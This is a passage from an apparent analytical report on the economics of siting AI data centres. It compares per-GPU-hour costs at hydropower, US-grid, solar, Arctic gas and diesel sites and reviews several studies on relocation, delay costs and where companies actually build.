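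| Site | Power price per kWh | PUE | Building cost compared with US average | Network and other costs per MW a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Northern hydropower grid | 3.5 cents | 1.08 | 1.1 times† | $0.15 million† |
| Ordinary US grid | 8.34 cents | 1.14 | 1.0 | $0.11 million |
| Desert solar and batteries | 27 cents | 1.14† | 1.0† | $0.11 million† |
| North Slope gas | 12 cents† | 1.08 | 2.0 times† | $0.40 million† |
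| Diesel-powered Arctic village | 56.6 cents | 1.08 | 2.0 times† | $1.00 million† |

The hydropower price is the middle of the range Nscale reportedly secured in Norway, and the diesel price is what a large user in Koyuk would pay. The solar price comes from the West Texas design by Newkirk and colleagues and includes replacing the batteries after 13 years. The PUE of 1.08 is close to the median for dry-cooled sites in the model by Zhang and colleagues.

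The North Slope price is the least certain of the five because STAK Energy has not disclosed what it will pay for gas. Repaying the power station would add about 10 cents per kilowatt-hour at 71% utilisation, and gas at an assumed $2 per thousand cubic feet would add about 2 cents. The estimate doubles the building cost, which is the low end of the range for other Arctic construction, because a developer on the North Slope can bring in factory-built modules.

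The "other costs" for the US site are what is left after subtracting chips, building and power from Epoch AI's total. They cover upkeep, staff and tax, and look low, but rounding in the larger items could easily have lowered them by $0.1 million. At the North Slope, the extra money pays for a 3% reserve of GPUs, a larger staff, freight and a network link. The village figure is for an assumed site of about half a megawatt, where two technicians look after 256 GPUs.

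| Site | Chips | Building | Network and other | Power | Total per useful GPU-hour | Compared with US grid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Northern hydropower grid | $2.11 | $0.58 | $0.05 | $0.08 | $2.82 | −2% |
| Ordinary US grid | $2.11 | $0.53 | $0.04 | $0.20 | $2.87 | – |
| Desert solar and batteries | $2.11 | $0.53 | $0.04 | $0.65 | $3.32 | +16% |
| North Slope gas | $2.11 | $1.05 | $0.14 | $0.27 | $3.57 | +24% |
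| Diesel-powered Arctic village | $2.11 | $1.05 | $0.34 | $1.28 | $4.78 | +67% |

Some rows do not add up exactly because of rounding.

The hydropower site is cheaper only because its electricity costs 12 cents less per GPU-hour. Its more expensive building and other site costs offset 7 cents of that saving. If the building cost 20% more than in the US instead of 10%, the two sites would cost the same.

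The cold itself saves very little money. At the US power price, cutting the PUE from 1.14 to 1.08 saves one cent per GPU-hour. Cooler chips also leak less current, which might save another cent or so.

On the North Slope, the cost would be $3.30 even with free electricity, well above the cost on the US grid. If the building cost no more than the US average, the site would still cost 6% more than the US one, so any advantage would have to come from speed.

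### Which input matters most

The next table starts from the US site at $2.87 and changes one input at a time. The lower utilisation figure adjusts the 71% for a site that also shuts down for 120 dark days.

| Input | Better case | Cost | Worse case | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip life | 7 years | $2.36 (−18%) | 3 years | $4.39 (+53%) |
| Utilisation | 90% | $2.31 (−20%) | 48% | $4.18 (+46%) |
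| Building cost | Half | $2.61 (−9%) | Double | $3.40 (+18%) |
| Power price | Half | $2.77 (−3%) | Double | $3.07 (+7%) |
| PUE | 1.05 | $2.85 (−1%) | 1.4 | $2.92 (+2%) |

Chip life and utilisation matter most because they determine how many working hours the cost of the chips is spread over. Location has little effect on chip life, so utilisation is the most important input that a remote site can change, and a remote site can easily lower it. The hydropower site's lead of 5 cents equals about 1.4 percentage points of utilisation, or five days of work a year, so a single long network outage would cancel it.

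The building is the next largest cost, which puts remote sites at a disadvantage. Doubling the construction cost raises the total more than doubling the power price does, although supporters of Arctic sites talk mostly about cheap energy and free cooling.

Power matters much more at an expensive site. In the diesel-powered village, it makes up 27% of the cost, so doubling its price again would raise the total by 27%. Idle hours also add more to the cost of off-grid sites than the table suggests, because the operator pays for the solar panels or turbines whether or not the chips use the electricity.

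A 10% rise in PUE costs as much as a 10% rise in the power price. But power prices at these sites differ by a factor of 16, while PUE at well-run sites varies by perhaps 10 or 15%.

### A model of ten countries

Phillips-Robins and colleagues ranked the inputs similarly using a different method. They modelled a 100 MW data centre with Blackwell chips in each of ten countries, and added up its income and costs over twelve years plus its value at the end. The total for the United States was roughly $10 billion. They then changed one input at a time.

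| Change to the US site | Loss of value |
|---|---|
| One-year delay | $543 million |
| Electricity price doubles | $441 million |
| State tax incentives end | $338 million |
| Three-month delay | $178 million |
| Hot climate instead of one like Finland's | $60 million |

The electricity result fits the equation above, in which doubling the power price adds about $59 million a year for 100 MW, or about $500 million over twelve years at the paper's 6% discount rate. In the paper, a hot climate costs as much as a 14% rise in the electricity price. That is close to the 11% extra that a cold site can pay for power before it loses its cooling saving.

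Their model includes the cost of delay, which the equation leaves out. The hydropower site saves about $16 million a year for 100 MW compared with the US grid, or roughly $134 million over twelve years, but a three-month delay would cost more than that. A developer choosing between Narvik and Ohio should therefore probably pick whichever can supply power first.

The study also estimates a lower cost of delay than Newkirk and colleagues do. A 100 MW Blackwell site earns nearly $200 million a month at first, so a year's delay would cost well over $2 billion if every lost GPU-hour counted. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate about a quarter of that, because a late site mostly postpones its income. Their figure seems better for a company that has not yet ordered its chips.

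Their country ranking gives little support to the idea that cold places are best. The United Arab Emirates comes first, about 3.5% ahead of the United States, because large projects there start running after about 22 months. Finland and Canada come just behind the United States, helped by cheap power and cool weather. Germany, where projects take 42 months, comes last. An extra year's delay in the United States would drop it to fifth, behind Finland and Canada.

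These rankings depend on small differences and rough timelines. The researchers have moderate to high confidence in their US timeline but less in the others. Their main ranking leaves out the war in Iran. If a long conflict caused a year's delay, more expensive construction and war insurance costs, the Emirates would be in sixth place, 7.8% behind the United States. The ten countries ranked do not include Norway, Sweden or Iceland.

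A stronger market for computing would add more to a site's value than any of these locations would. In the model, 5% more revenue raises a site's value by about 8.5%, which is more than twice the Emirates' lead over the United States.

### Moving bits instead of watts

In *Moving bits instead of watts*, Qu, Shi and colleagues (2026) make the most ambitious case for remote sites. They ask whether companies could avoid long waits for grid connections by building where energy is plentiful and sending the work there over fibre-optic cables.

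The researchers began with 12,445 existing clusters of data centres and four forecasts of growth to 2030. They estimated construction costs in more than 4,000 regions, based on power, water, fibre, land and the best cooling system for each climate. They then used a second model to place the new data centres. It calculated hour by hour which sites and power supplies had the lowest total cost, with a penalty for any capacity that could not get power. The researchers ran this model under nine climate policies for each growth forecast, giving 36 scenarios.

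Most of the work they move is not batch work. They assume that 25% of AI computing can wait or run anywhere in the world, and that 5% of all computing has to stay close to its users. The rest can move as long as an answer comes back within 100 milliseconds. By their figures for cable speed and routes, a server can be up to about 7,900 km from its users, so one in northern Norway could serve all of Europe.

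If grids and power plants were expanded locally, 10–15% of the world's data centre capacity would still be waiting for a connection in 2030. According to the model, moving the work would bring more than 95% of that delayed capacity online and cut construction costs by 44–47%, energy costs by 17–20% and carbon dioxide emissions by 38%.

Canada gains the most capacity. If AI grows slowly, it receives 46.7% of the relocated capacity, thanks to hydropower, cold weather and cheap land. Norway receives 17.8%, Sweden 4.9% and Finland 3.8%. If AI grows fast, Canada's share falls to 29.3% as good sites run short. The Nordic countries also run out of room, and much of the capacity leaving Europe goes to the Middle East instead. Nearly 90% of all relocated capacity comes from the United States and Europe.

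In the slow-growth case, building at the remote site cuts construction from $17.7 to $9.6 per watt, but these figures leave out chips, servers and networking equipment, which are most of the cost. If that equipment costs $26 per watt at both sites, total capital cost falls from $43.7 to $35.6 per watt, a saving of about 19%. The comparison also assumes that the local site has to build its own power supply. A company that can get an ordinary grid connection at home would save much less, or nothing, by building at the remote site.

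The energy saving would cut a US power bill by 17–20%, or about 4 cents per GPU-hour, which is just over 1% of the total cost.

Some of the model's uncertainties are larger than the differences between the best sites. The researchers' construction costs differed from published figures for 51 markets by 11.5% overall. The model sets no limit on how much data the cables can carry, although the researchers found that a few routes could fill up if the work involved a lot of images and video. It also leaves out data security, energy security and compensation for environmental damage in the countries that host the data centres. A bank or a government may be unable to send its data abroad, even to a cheaper site.

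The results for Norway need particular care because a region can have surplus energy and still lack grid capacity, as Statnett's halt on new reservations north of Svartisen shows. This is less of a problem in the model, where more than 60% of new Nordic capacity generates its own power. But a developer who has to build a wind farm cannot assume the hydropower price of 3.5 cents.

Moving work to a cheaper site can raise or lower emissions. In the model, moving it from Central and Western Europe to the Nordic countries cuts emissions by 20.9 million tonnes a year, but moving it from Europe to North Africa adds 16.8 million. The model minimizes cost, so it sometimes moves work to a site with dirtier power.

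### Where companies are building

In *Concentrated siting of AI data centers drives regional power-system stress*, Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026) studied where companies are likely to put AI data centres, rather than which sites would be cheapest. They used language models to search company reports, policy documents and news coverage from 2015 to 2025 for plans and the reasons behind them. North America, Western Europe and the Asia–Pacific region hold more than 90% of the computing capacity they project. Fewer than ten US states and countries account for nearly two-thirds of the electricity demand.

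The study describes the Nordic countries as a low-carbon computing zone with hydropower, wind and a cool climate, but places the main centres of demand in Oregon, Virginia, Iowa, Texas and Ireland. Its method is a weak guide to companies' motives because it relies heavily on their public statements, and a company may be more willing to discuss renewable energy than tax breaks.

Chen and colleagues also calculate a stress index, which compares the electricity demand of a region's data centres with its power generation. They treat values above 0.25 as a sign that a region may need new power lines or extra supply at peak times. Ireland approaches 0.5 by 2030, while Texas stays below 0.1. The index doesn't capture the real limits in northern Norway, which are peak demand on cold days and the capacity of the power lines. The region looks safe by this measure because Narvik's first phase would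 use only about 7% of its electricity.

Satellite images and permits give more direct evidence. Epoch AI uses them to track 96 large AI data centres with a combined 15.1 GW of computing equipment. The United States has the most, led by Texas with 14 sites and Ohio and Virginia with 7 each. The largest, in New Carlisle, Indiana, draws 1,037 MW. The fifth largest, at 473 MW, is in Johor Bahru, Malaysia, less than two degrees from the equator. The list probably overstates the American share, because Epoch AI has concentrated on US sites and estimates that it covers only 46% of the world's AI computing capacity.

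In both the models and practice, the supply of power decides where data centres go, and cold weather does not. Epoch AI attributes the concentration of data centres in Texas and the Midwest to plentiful natural gas and lighter regulation. Northern hydropower is also attractive both in the models and in practice, as Microsoft's commitment at Narvik shows, though Narvik's 230 MW first phase is small compared with the largest American sites.

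They disagree most about the United States. In the study by Qu and colleagues, large amounts of computing move from there to Canada, while American companies mostly stay and generate their own power when getting a grid connection is slow. Speed probably explains much of the difference. Phillips-Robins and colleagues found that US projects with their own power began running after an average of 13 months, and those that relied on the grid after 25. Their model uses 18 and 30 months because they expect future projects to take longer.

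Staying can make financial sense even if Qu and colleagues are right about construction costs. Their remote site saves about $8.1 million per megawatt compared with a local site that generates its own power. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that opening a year and a half late costs about $8.8 million per megawatt. A company that could open in Texas a year and a half sooner than in Quebec would therefore lose money by moving.
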